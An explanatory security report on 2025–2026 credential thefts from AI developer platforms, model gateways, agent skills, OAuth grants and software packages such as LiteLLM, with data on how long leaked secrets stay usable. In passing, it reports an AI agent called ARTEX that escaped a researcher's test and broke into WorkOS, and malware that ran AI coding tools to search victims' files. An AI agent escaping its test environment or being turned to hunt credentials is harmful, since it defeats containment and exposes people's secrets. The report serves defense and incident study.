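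After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers repaired 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the skill's files. The researchers also count 107 repositories that removed such secrets, which would be all of them, so the two figures don't quite agree. Either way, the repair was incomplete, because the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control and that don't change when the original does. Malicious code also spread through forks. The researchers found one attacker's code in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

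Removing a secret from the original therefore protects nobody if the credential still works. The developer has to revoke it with the service that issued it. The sandbox tests used fake credentials, so they do not show how many of the real credentials in those forks were still valid.

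## Gateways and hosting platforms that hold keys for many customers

A malicious skill can steal only the credentials that one user's agent can reach, but model gateways and hosting platforms store working keys for many programs, and often many companies, in one place. In October 2026, attackers broke into a series of AI developer platforms, mostly in search of such keys.

### Why the keys have to stay readable

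A model gateway is a server that forwards requests to several AI model providers and holds the keys for all of them. Suppose a company runs 200 programs that use models from four providers. Without a gateway, each program needs copies of the providers' keys. With a gateway such as the open-source program LiteLLM, an administrator can enter the four provider keys once and give each program a separate key that works only at the gateway. The gateway checks that key, attaches the right provider's key to the request and forwards the request to the provider.

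If a program leaks its gateway key, a thief can use only the models the administrator allowed for that program, and the administrator can cancel the key without disrupting the other 199 programs. The gateway can store these keys as hashes, but it needs the providers' keys in readable form while it runs. An intruder who takes over the gateway gets only four provider keys, but each may be tied to the account that pays for the whole company's use of that provider.

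A hosting platform runs its customers' programs on its own servers. Customers store API keys, database passwords and other secrets on the platform as environment variables, and the platform supplies them whenever it starts a program. Because a program may crash and need to restart at any hour, the platform must be able to recover every customer's secrets without waiting for anyone to type in a password or give approval.

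These variables also cover a wider range of services than a gateway's keys. One small company's program may need credentials for a model provider, a database, a payment service and an email service, and the platform stores all four alongside every other customer's.

### What encryption at rest protects

Hosting platforms can encrypt stored variables. A common design keeps the encrypted values in a database and the keys needed to decrypt them in a separate key management service, so a thief who copies only the database cannot read the values. To start a program, the platform fetches the encrypted variables and sends a request to the key management service. The service checks that the request comes from an authorized system, then either decrypts the variables or supplies a key to decrypt them.

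An intruder who obtains the platform's internal credentials can send the same request. The service authorizes requests based on their credentials, so it decrypts the variables as it would for the platform, and the intruder doesn't have to break the encryption. Capital One's encrypted files were exposed in much the same way in 2019.

Encryption still helps if the intruder never gets that far. In an earlier breach at Vercel, another hosting company, attackers took the customer credentials that were not encrypted, according to Forrester's *Game Over For Trust*. Separate decryption also leaves a record of requests, and a key management service can limit their number, whereas someone who steals a master key can decrypt everything on their own computer, where the platform can't monitor it.

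### Twelve platforms in four weeks

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, Wiz, 2026) counts at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and three more in the first days of November. The table covers nine of these twelve, using what was known by mid-November. A dash means that Wiz's overview gives no figure.

| Platform | Date in 2026 | What was exposed | Share affected | Known cause |
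|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brev (NVIDIA) | October 4–20 | Possibly SSH keys to customers' virtual machines | – | Undisclosed |
| Fireworks AI | October 6 and 24 | Secrets, billing data, datasets, partial model weights | A "limited number" of accounts | Misused internal credentials, then a breach at a cloud supplier |
| Zeabur | October 14 | Environment variables targeted | – | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | October 15 | Environment variables targeted | – | Stolen credentials |
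| OpenCode | October 16–17 | API keys | 1.4% of Console users | An old system |
| Railway | October 20–21 | Environment variables, tokens for linked accounts | At most 1.85% of workspaces | Flaw in build isolation, then a misconfigured cloud login |
| Warp | October 23 | Agent logs and usage data | Roughly 1% of users | A supplier |
| Northflank | October 30 | Environment variables | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
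| Trigger.dev | November 1 | Environment variables | A "subset" of organizations | An exploit, not described |

The other three are Andromeda (October 9), CommandCode (October 28) and Chainstack (October 29–31).

Even some of the known causes are only partly explained. Zeabur and Lightning AI attribute their breaches to stolen credentials without saying how they were stolen. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks had not explained by mid-November how its internal credentials were first compromised. Trigger.dev's notice, *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), says that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the affected account owners, but does not describe the flaw.

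Northflank told its customers to assume that every environment variable had been decrypted. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) gives the company's timeline. A warning from Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC, an engineer looked at it a minute later, and the first change to the network followed at 12:02. Even a response this fast cannot protect keys that have already been copied, and users reported unauthorized use of AI keys they had stored on Northflank.

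The attackers had similar aims at many of these companies, and Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of an attack by a swarm of AI agents. Northflank noticed that some internet addresses resembled those in Wiz's report. But Read and McCarthy found no flaw or supplier common to all the incidents, and Wiz has not confirmed that one group was responsible. Several groups that buy the same tools and sell to the same market would leave similar traces.

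The WorkOS break-in shows that such similarities can mislead. The agent that entered WorkOS had escaped from a security researcher's test. Railway, which was attacked in the same month, described its attacker's software as similar to ARTEX, the program behind that agent. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) also grouped WorkOS with two of the platforms on Wiz's list.

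Zeabur announced that it would shut down because of the incident, so even customers whose secrets were not stolen have to find another host.

### How an intruder crossed Railway

Railway is a US company that builds and runs applications for developers, many of whom keep keys for AI services on its platform. Its engineers Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *Incident Report*. They report that several customers' builds, the jobs that turn source code into a runnable program, shared one virtual machine, with software meant to keep them apart.

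At 07:28 UTC on October 20, the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to partly escape one build and read files on the machine that ran it. The attacker found a credential there that Railway's build servers used with other internal systems, for example to store finished programs.

Railway had meant this credential only for completing a build. The attacker tried it on various systems without success until Temporal, the program that scheduled the build tasks, accepted it as a trusted client. Temporal's task history included the environment variables supplied to each build, so some customers' secrets were kept there as well as in the store meant for them. Antipov (2026), in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы*, reports that the attacker read the histories of 353 builds.

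One of those builds was for Railway's own support site. The build credential also gave access to saved copies of source code, so the attacker could retrieve the repository containing the code for many of Railway's services. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the attacker downloaded customers' code. But the attacker could use Railway's own code to see how the internal systems fit together and set many AI agents to look for weaknesses.

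At 13:58, six and a half hours after the attacker first used the flaw, an engineer received an alert about unusual requests to the store of finished builds. Railway stopped all builds at 17:03 and replaced the stolen credential at 17:28. It also restricted what the build servers could reach. After builds resumed, the attacker tried again to break out of one and failed. But Railway did not yet know that the attacker had its code.

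The attacker found a misconfigured login mechanism in that code, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. The mechanism used OIDC, a standard that lets one system vouch to another for the identity of a person or program. Railway's cloud account trusted the wrong identities, so the attacker could obtain temporary cloud credentials. The attacker used these to get an SSH key, then used the key to reach a management server that held what was needed to decrypt customers' variables. Antipov reports that the attacker sent requests to the key management service from 04:42 to 07:14 UTC on October 21, mostly to obtain keys for AI providers. Railway had removed the attacker completely by 09:24, about 26 hours after the first exploit.

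The attack depended on two systems that accepted credentials they should have rejected. A list of what the build credential was meant to open would not have included the scheduler's histories or the cloud account. The copied code also remained useful after Railway replaced the credential. It made the misconfigured login much easier to find, though it probably didn't create that fault, which could have been exploited without the code.

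### Why the share stayed below two percent

Railway says the attacker may have decrypted variables from at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. The true number may be lower, because the logs show which workspaces' variables the attacker could have decrypted but not which values the attacker obtained. Railway confirmed the theft of tokens for linked accounts, including GitHub accounts, from 1,852 users. It revoked the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts.

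Limited time may be one reason the share was so low. The attacker had access to the key management service for about two and a half hours. If the real number was 100,000, the attacker decrypted the variables of roughly 660 workspaces a minute and would have needed nearly six days to go through all 5.4 million. Making the attacker send requests to a service that Railway controlled may therefore have protected most customers, even though the encryption did not protect those the attacker chose.

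The attacker was also selective. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker was after AI providers' credentials, which most workspaces may not have had. If one workspace in fifty held such a key, the attacker could have decrypted the keys in nearly all of those workspaces without exceeding the 1.85% limit. The small share would then reflect the attacker's aims more than Railway's defenses.

It isn't clear whether Railway interrupted the theft. The last decryption request came eight minutes before Railway stopped builds for the second time, and about two hours before it removed the attacker. Railway's engineers were closing off routes throughout the night and may have blocked this one, or the attacker may have finished.

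Comparing Railway's figure with OpenCode's 1.4% or Warp's 1% means little because each company divides by its own total of users or workspaces, which may include many idle accounts, as Moltbook's total did. A customer with a production database on the platform has more to lose than someone who opened a free workspace and never returned.

Railway's emergency measures also made it harder for customers to replace their keys safely. Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, advised all customers at 20:44 UTC on October 21 to replace every secret they had stored. But Railway had paused deployments, so customers could not yet roll out new versions of their programs, and anyone who canceled an old key right away risked breaking a running program. Railway did not restore builds for all plans until 22:49 the next day. Meanwhile, it had asked AI providers to revoke the exposed keys.

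### From stolen key to bill

Thieves used the keys from Railway to run up about $740,000 in unauthorized AI charges. A few keys with high limits could account for the whole sum, so the average of $7.40 per workspace across 100,000 workspaces is misleading. Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to cover any charges they refuse to refund.

Such LLMjacking pays well because a thief can sell access without finding a buyer for anyone's private data. Brokers resell the access to people who want to use expensive models cheaply. Some buyers may want it for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Railway believes its attacker planned to sell the keys for this purpose, and OpenCode and CommandCode also attributed their breaches to distillation. The evidence for that motive is weaker than the evidence of theft, since ordinary resale would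 also produce many requests to the best models.

Read and McCarthy followed two companies' keys after a platform breach. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request, during a one-minute check of keys from several organizations. For days afterward, the two keys received only 14 to 120 calls a day, with calls to one key coming about a minute apart from calls to the other. This pattern suggests that one program was checking whether the keys still worked.

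Heavy use of one key began four days after the thief first tested it. Until then, the only sign of theft was a handful of calls from an unfamiliar address. Over the next 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90% succeeded. The key's permissions allowed requests in many regions, so the thief could spread the calls across them, and Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6%. The two cases together involved about 2.5 million calls and $100,000 in charges, according to press coverage that Bot Mutiny summarizes.

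Larger bills are possible. Investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). These figures come from companies that called in investigators, so they probably overstate a typical loss. A spending limit would have reduced these charges.

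The Railway breach may have led to cryptocurrency theft as well as fraudulent AI charges. *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets* (Stone, 2026) reports that researcher Taylor Monahan linked the breach to the theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency from more than 200 addresses. Railway has not confirmed the link. If Monahan is right, about a third of the known financial loss came from a type of secret that was probably not the attacker's main target. Most cryptocurrency transfers can't be reversed, whereas an AI provider can cancel a fraudulent bill.

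### Searches for gateways and stored keys

Attackers also search the open internet for systems that store keys. Amazon's decoy servers recorded automated searches for model gateways, and a 90-day decoy study by Wiz found attackers seeking stored keys. Decoys can't measure how often these searches succeed against real systems. Greig reports that Google expects more attacks on the software that routes requests between models. Attackers have already compromised the software packages of one such program, LiteLLM.

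Attackers can also collect many credentials from small stores. In the React2Keys thefts, they took more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, an average of fewer than three per server. Automation made the total comparable to the 80,000 credentials stolen from the single platform in the earlier example.

### Conversations as credential stores

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. It initially saw no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' datasets, but by November 9 investigators had found that some were affected. Another intrusion took place on October 24, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

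Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to sort customers' conversations with Notion AI by type of use. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the stolen data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into those chats. A week later, Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* that third-party API keys had been exposed.

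Most of the transcripts did not identify their authors or workspaces. That protects privacy to some extent, but an attacker can use an API key without knowing whose it is. The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls. This probably kept many credentials out of the stolen data, since printed output was the most common source of leaks in the study of agent skills.

Notion had not expected Fireworks to have the transcripts. Fireworks had promised to retain no data but kept some anyway, according to a Notion help page quoted in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Fireworks says its inference service keeps no data by default and was not affected. A customer can hardly check such a promise from outside, so it is safer to remove credentials before sending a conversation to a supplier.

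Notion's customers also learned of the theft late. Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that the attacker had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain only synthetic tests. On November 6 it warned that the attacker might have accessed customer data, and Notion contacted the affected customers on November 9. If the thief copied the transcripts on October 24, any key in them was exposed for 16 days before its owner heard about it, whereas the keys that Wiz followed were tested within half an hour.

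Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the attacker used old agent records to get into other systems. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of agent traces, the step-by-step records of coding sessions, and the attacker obtained that key from Fireworks. The key gave read-only access to the bucket, but a few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Some of these credentials opened online services that Cursor's staff used, where the attacker found archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

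With one of the stolen credentials, the attacker then placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor users download add-ons. The copy was available for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed in the traces. That share doesn't capture the bucket's full blast radius, which extended to people whose conversations were never in it.

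Most of the traces were from 2025, yet some of the credentials in them still worked in the autumn of 2026. Cursor has since replaced all the credentials its internal systems use and begun scanning more of its data for secrets. Its main product was unaffected because Cursor releases it from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never reached.

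## How a theft spreads through OAuth grants and software packages

The attacker who read Cursor's old agent traces found credentials in them, used those to enter other services, and found more credentials there. A theft spreads whenever a stolen credential opens another store of credentials.

A credential theft often spreads from one company to the next through OAuth grants and software packages. A standing OAuth grant lets one company's service access another company's account until someone revokes it. A software package runs on every machine where it is installed, usually with all the permissions of the person or build system that installed it.

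### Drift: a chatbot with keys to hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, offered connections to 58 outside services, CyberScoop reported. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support requests. An administrator approved the connection once, and Drift then stored the resulting OAuth tokens in its own Amazon cloud account because it had to present them to Salesforce.

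Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports Mandiant's findings on the theft. Between March and June 2025, an attacker explored Salesloft's GitHub account and copied code and secrets. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services account and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain at the time how the attacker got into either account. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (SpecterOps, 2025) attributes the entry into the Amazon account to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. If so, every connected customer's Salesforce data depended on the security of a code repository the customer had never seen.

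From August 8 to 18, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and Snowflake tokens, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. People paste credentials like these into support requests, so a company's support records can become an unplanned credential store.

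Salesloft says it notified all affected customers but does not say how many there were. Larsen of Google told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That count may include some from which the attacker took nothing useful.

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, described its own case in detail. The attacker spent several days exploring Cloudflare's Salesforce account, then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on August 17. Cloudflare searched the same text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no sign of misuse. The theft spread no further, but Cloudflare's response may not be the reason, because the attacker had six days to use the tokens before Cloudflare first heard of the theft on August 23.

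Gainsight, one of the victims of the Drift theft, sells software that also connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. In November 2025 Salesforce warned that intruders might have used Gainsight's connection to reach customers' data, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* traces the attack to the Drift theft and reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. Some of the companies with those accounts may already have been among the 700.

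The damage to each customer depended on what it had connected to Drift. The attacker also used Drift's tokens for Google Workspace, but these opened only the few mailboxes linked to Drift. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, so it considered the risk to its customers' data much lower. Secureworks, which the same notice covers, had shut down its Drift connections in April, four months before the thefts.

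The theft also did not spread to Salesloft's other products. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in them and confirmed that Salesloft ran them separately from Drift. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce ended the thefts from Salesforce by revoking all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, Context.ai released office tools whose AI agents wrote documents and could act in a user's other accounts. In March 2026, it found and stopped an intruder in the Amazon account that ran the product, and told one customer. In *Security Update* (2026), published on April 19, Context.ai acknowledged that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

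One of those users was an employee of the hosting company Vercel who had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when granting the product permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but according to Context.ai, Vercel's Google Workspace settings let an employee make such a grant.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, reached internal systems, and decrypted customers' environment variables. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers.

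The start of the chain is less certain. Forrester reports that a Context.ai employee downloaded credential-stealing malware along with a cheat for the game Roblox. Arcade, which sells authorization tools for agents, noted on April 21 that Context.ai had not disclosed how the intruder got into its Amazon account.

Vercel describes the affected customers as a "limited subset" and says a wider review found a small number of additional accounts, but it has never published a count. Context.ai doesn't say how many tokens it lost either, though Vercel believes the theft may have affected hundreds of the product's users at many organizations.

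### What Vercel's "sensitive" setting protected

According to SANS, a security training organization, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, stressed after the breach that the company encrypted all customer environment variables. Customers could also mark a variable as sensitive, which limited when Vercel would decrypt it. Vercel's systems had to decrypt an ordinary variable whenever a team member looked it up, but could decrypt a sensitive one only during builds, according to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*.

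The breach therefore allows a comparison between variables that customers had marked as sensitive and those they had not, since both were on the same platform when the same attacker broke in. In April, Vercel said it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed any sensitive variables, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. The current version of Vercel's bulletin, last updated on October 16 to close the incident, omits that statement. However, it still describes the stolen variables as non-sensitive, and its advice to replace variables covers only those not marked as sensitive, so Vercel has apparently not changed its finding.

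This is good evidence that the setting works. Customers had presumably marked the secrets they cared about most, which a thief would also want most, yet all the known losses were unmarked secrets. But the finding depends on how complete Vercel's logs are. The setting would also protect much less against an intruder inside the build system, as at Railway, because builds need the decrypted values.

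Vercel has not published how many customers used the setting that marks variables as sensitive. Its lesson *Sensitive Env Vars*, updated in July 2026, teaches customers to convert an ordinary variable into a sensitive one and then make their team's new variables sensitive by default. Customers who had never used the setting had stored all their API keys and database passwords as ordinary variables.

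Vercel has since changed the setting twice. In April 2026, its command-line tool began treating new variables for live sites and previews as sensitive unless the user opted out, according to release notes on NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*. By late August, Vercel had replaced the setting with two variable types, Config and Secret. Team members can read a saved Config value but not a saved Secret, according to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*.

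A user now has to choose between the Config and Secret types, which should prevent most oversights, but someone in a hurry can still save an API key as Config. Vercel also retired a policy that let a company force every new variable for live sites and previews to be sensitive. According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, it did so because the policy also covered settings that weren't secret. Companies that relied on the policy now have weaker protection.

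Older variables are again the weak point, because Vercel did not convert ordinary variables into Secrets. If an outside service created the variable, the customer has to disconnect the service, replace its credentials and reconnect it.

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and distributes it as a package. Together with GitHub, Microsoft and others, the company confirmed that the attacker had not altered any of its packages, though this may have been luck. A malicious version of Next.js could have run on the machines of developers who had never stored anything with Vercel.

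### Packages that steal the means to publish more packages

In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, or about two per machine, according to Ganesan. To find them, the malware ran AI coding tools already installed on those machines. Such tools can usually read any file their user can, so malware that runs them can use them to search the user's files.

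Some developers also keep tokens on their machines for publishing their own packages. The Shai-Hulud worm stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and published copies of itself in the packages its victims maintained. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 294,842 occurrences of secrets on 6,943 machines in the worm's second wave, or about 42 per machine. A key that appears in ten files counts as ten occurrences, so these machines did not necessarily hold twenty times as many credentials as those in the Nx attack.

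A worm like this keeps growing only if each infected machine leads, on average, to more than one new infection. Suppose 2% of infected machines hold a usable publishing token, and each token leads to 40 more infections. Each infected machine then leads to 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 machines for every one infected at the start. If 3% hold a usable token, the average is 1.2, and the worm grows until someone removes the packages or it runs out of machines to infect. Ganesan attributes Shai-Hulud to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Short-lived tokens would reduce the share of infected machines that hold a usable one.

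### LiteLLM, March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, an open-source security scanner, when building their software. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP put malicious code into Trivy. The security company SOCRadar traces this to a credential that its owner had replaced but not fully revoked. When LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner, the attackers obtained the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. On March 24 they used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

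The malware ran whenever any Python program started on an affected machine, whether or not that program used LiteLLM. Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. The researcher who discovered the malware, for example, had received the package through an MCP plugin in the Cursor editor, according to HackerNoon.

The login company Okta reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for a little over five hours. It estimates hundreds of thousands of downloads in that time, based on the package's usual rate of 96 million a month. An even pace would give roughly 700,000 over five hours, but that includes downloads by projects set to install an older version, which did not get the malware. Downloads also overstate the number of victims, since an automated build may download the same package every time it runs.

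In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 automated build pipelines, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as files from such pipelines. If that is correct, there may have been far fewer pipelines. SOCRadar lists LiteLLM's official Docker image and cloud service as unaffected.

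LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate repository and adopted PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Stealing one token was no longer enough to publish a malicious version.

### LiteLLM, October 2026: a key nobody revoked

Seven months later, an attacker took over the new release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes each step. On May 27, a LiteLLM developer had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

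On October 10 the attacker used this key to enter the agent platform, whose agents were supposed to open pull requests on GitHub. LiteLLM had given the platform an OAuth token for that job from its GitHub organization owner's account, without narrowing the token's scope. The attacker took the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm sensitive changes with a second factor, but that check didn't apply to this type of token.

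That same evening, the attacker ran automated jobs in internal repositories to collect the secrets supplied to those jobs, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The attacker deleted the job records within minutes, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

Two of LiteLLM's controls could still have stopped the release. The first allowed only certain people to approve changes to the release repository. It blocked the attacker's first attempt, but the attacker then used the owner's token to turn it off and directed the release process to a lookalike repository. The second required a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement that week to publish updates faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker had tokens from two engineers,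 and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

Wang acknowledges that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the office-device requirement. Keeping the requirement might have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, but a token limited to opening pull requests would have protected the release process much better. Revoking the master key in May would have prevented this attack.

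The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on October 21. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The corresponding Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Five days after the release, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through it.

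Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the tokens of AI coding tools. On machines that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it also took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

### Which credential made the largest jump

The table compares the five chains whose course is best known.

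| Chain | Systems entered, in order | Credential behind the largest jump | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account, Drift's Amazon account, customers' Salesforce accounts | Customers' OAuth tokens | Over 700 organizations, potentially |
| Vercel | Context.ai's Amazon account, an employee's Google and Vercel accounts, Vercel's internal systems | An employee's "Allow All" token | A "limited subset" of customers |
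| Shai-Hulud | One package maintainer's machine after another | Publishing tokens | 6,943 machines in the second wave |
| LiteLLM, March | Trivy, LiteLLM's build system, users' machines | LiteLLM's PyPI token | Over 2,500 organizations |
| LiteLLM, October | Agent platform, GitHub organization, release process, users' machines | The GitHub owner's token | About 49,000 downloads |

How far an attacker got depended little on the number of steps. At Vercel and in LiteLLM's October case, the attacker got so far because one token permitted much more than its task required. Narrower scopes would have stopped both attacks earlier. They would have helped less in the Drift case, where each token opened only one customer's account and the harm came from storing so many tokens in one place.

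Limiting a publishing token's scope also does little to contain the damage if the token is stolen, because even a single package may run on thousands of machines. The remaining protection is for developers who use the package to pin it to a specific version, and those who had pinned LiteLLM got none of the malicious releases.

A theft that spreads through OAuth grants is easier to stop than one that spreads through software packages. Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off the attacker's access to hundreds of Salesforce accounts at once, because Drift's tokens all belonged to one application. PyPI could stop further downloads of LiteLLM's malicious versions almost as quickly, but it could not recover the credentials those versions had already stolen. Dozens of services had issued those credentials, so each victim had to work out which ones its machines had held and replace them one by one.

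## How long leaked secrets stay usable and how soon they are abused

Replacing stolen credentials one by one takes time, and many owners never do it. Nearly two-thirds of the working secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Thieves act much faster, and in a test with decoy keys in August and September 2026, they tried some keys within ten seconds of taking them.

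### The first large scans

Most of the evidence on lifetimes concerns secrets that developers publish by accident, because researchers can collect them without breaking into anything. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of such leaks on GitHub. From October 2017 to April 2018, the researchers queried GitHub's search service every half hour and downloaded new files likely to contain keys. They also searched a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories, about 13% of all open-source ones.

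The search covered only API keys for 11 platforms, such as Google and Amazon, and four kinds of private key, all of which have a distinctive format. Filters then rejected strings that contained English words, obvious patterns or an unusual degree of randomness for their type. About 99% of the matches passed, which left 201,642 different secrets.

For ethical reasons, Meli and colleagues never tried any of the keys they found. They looked up a sample of 240 on GitHub and judged from the surrounding code whether each was a real secret or something harmless, such as a test key. From this sample they estimated that 89% of all the keys were sensitive, but not how many still worked.

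About 6% of the secrets disappeared from GitHub within an hour of discovery, just over 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days. None of the owners who removed a secret but kept the repository rewrote its history, so anyone could still read the secret in an earlier version. Removing a key from a file doesn't revoke it either, so the share of secrets made harmless may have been well below 19%.

In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023), Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues searched 337,171 container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. They chose images on Docker Hub by search term, took one version of each, and added samples from thousands of private image stores that anyone on the internet could read. They found secrets in 8.5% of the images, for a total of 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets.

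Dahlmanns and colleagues didn't test API secrets either, so they had to filter out false matches by other means. The most common match was an example key from Amazon's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times. They could check whether private keys were in use, because a server that relies on a private key shows visitors the matching public key. They scanned the internet for servers using the leaked keys and found 275,269, which shared 740 keys. Only 1.4% of the leaked private keys were visibly in use, but each of those was used by about 370 servers on average, probably because many people run copies of the same image.

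### GitGuardian's count for 2025

The largest recent count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company scans commits (saved changes to a repository) for more than 550 types of secret. For some types, it can check with the issuing service whether the secret still works.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew faster, by 43% to about 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The number of active developers rose by a third, about as much as the number of secrets. The increase therefore reflects more people writing more code, and there is no sign that the average developer became more careless.

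Secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, or 4.5% of the total. They include 113,000 keys for the model provider DeepSeek and keys for the search services, databases and other tools that developers connect to models. Part of the growth may come from the scanner detecting secrets for more services than before.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. The rest may include canceled keys, placeholders, and keys that the scanner could not test. Popular setup guides for MCP servers often include instructions to put API keys directly into these files, so many developers who leaked a key this way were following a guide.

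### Do AI coding assistants cause leaks?

Commits written with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. These figures don't support the conclusion that the assistant doubles the risk.

The 1.5% is apparently the number of secrets per hundred commits, not the share of commits that leak something. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives this rate, and GitGuardian labels its chart of these rates as secrets per 1,000 commits. A commit with ten secrets therefore counts ten times. If commits made with Claude Code contain twice as much new code as the average commit, they could have twice as many secrets but the same number per line.

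Commits made with coding assistants probably also differ from the baseline in other ways. People often use assistants to build new apps that need keys for outside services, while the baseline includes small corrections and text edits that don't need keys. New developers may also make more mistakes, and 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. GitGuardian (2026) cautions that the leaks may reflect human mistakes, since less experienced developers can ignore an assistant's warnings or tell it to include a key.

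Meli and colleagues found only small differences in GitHub activity between developers whose repositories had leaked secrets and a random group of developers, which is some evidence against inexperience as the explanation. But activity is a rough measure of experience, and the data predate coding assistants.

Project size doesn't clearly explain the gap either. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024), which looked at bug reports and similar discussions instead of code, concludes that smaller projects are more prone to leaks. But it reports 31 leaks per hundred repositories for the smallest projects, 32 for the largest, and 12 to 18 for those in between. The largest projects presumably also have far more discussions where secrets could leak.

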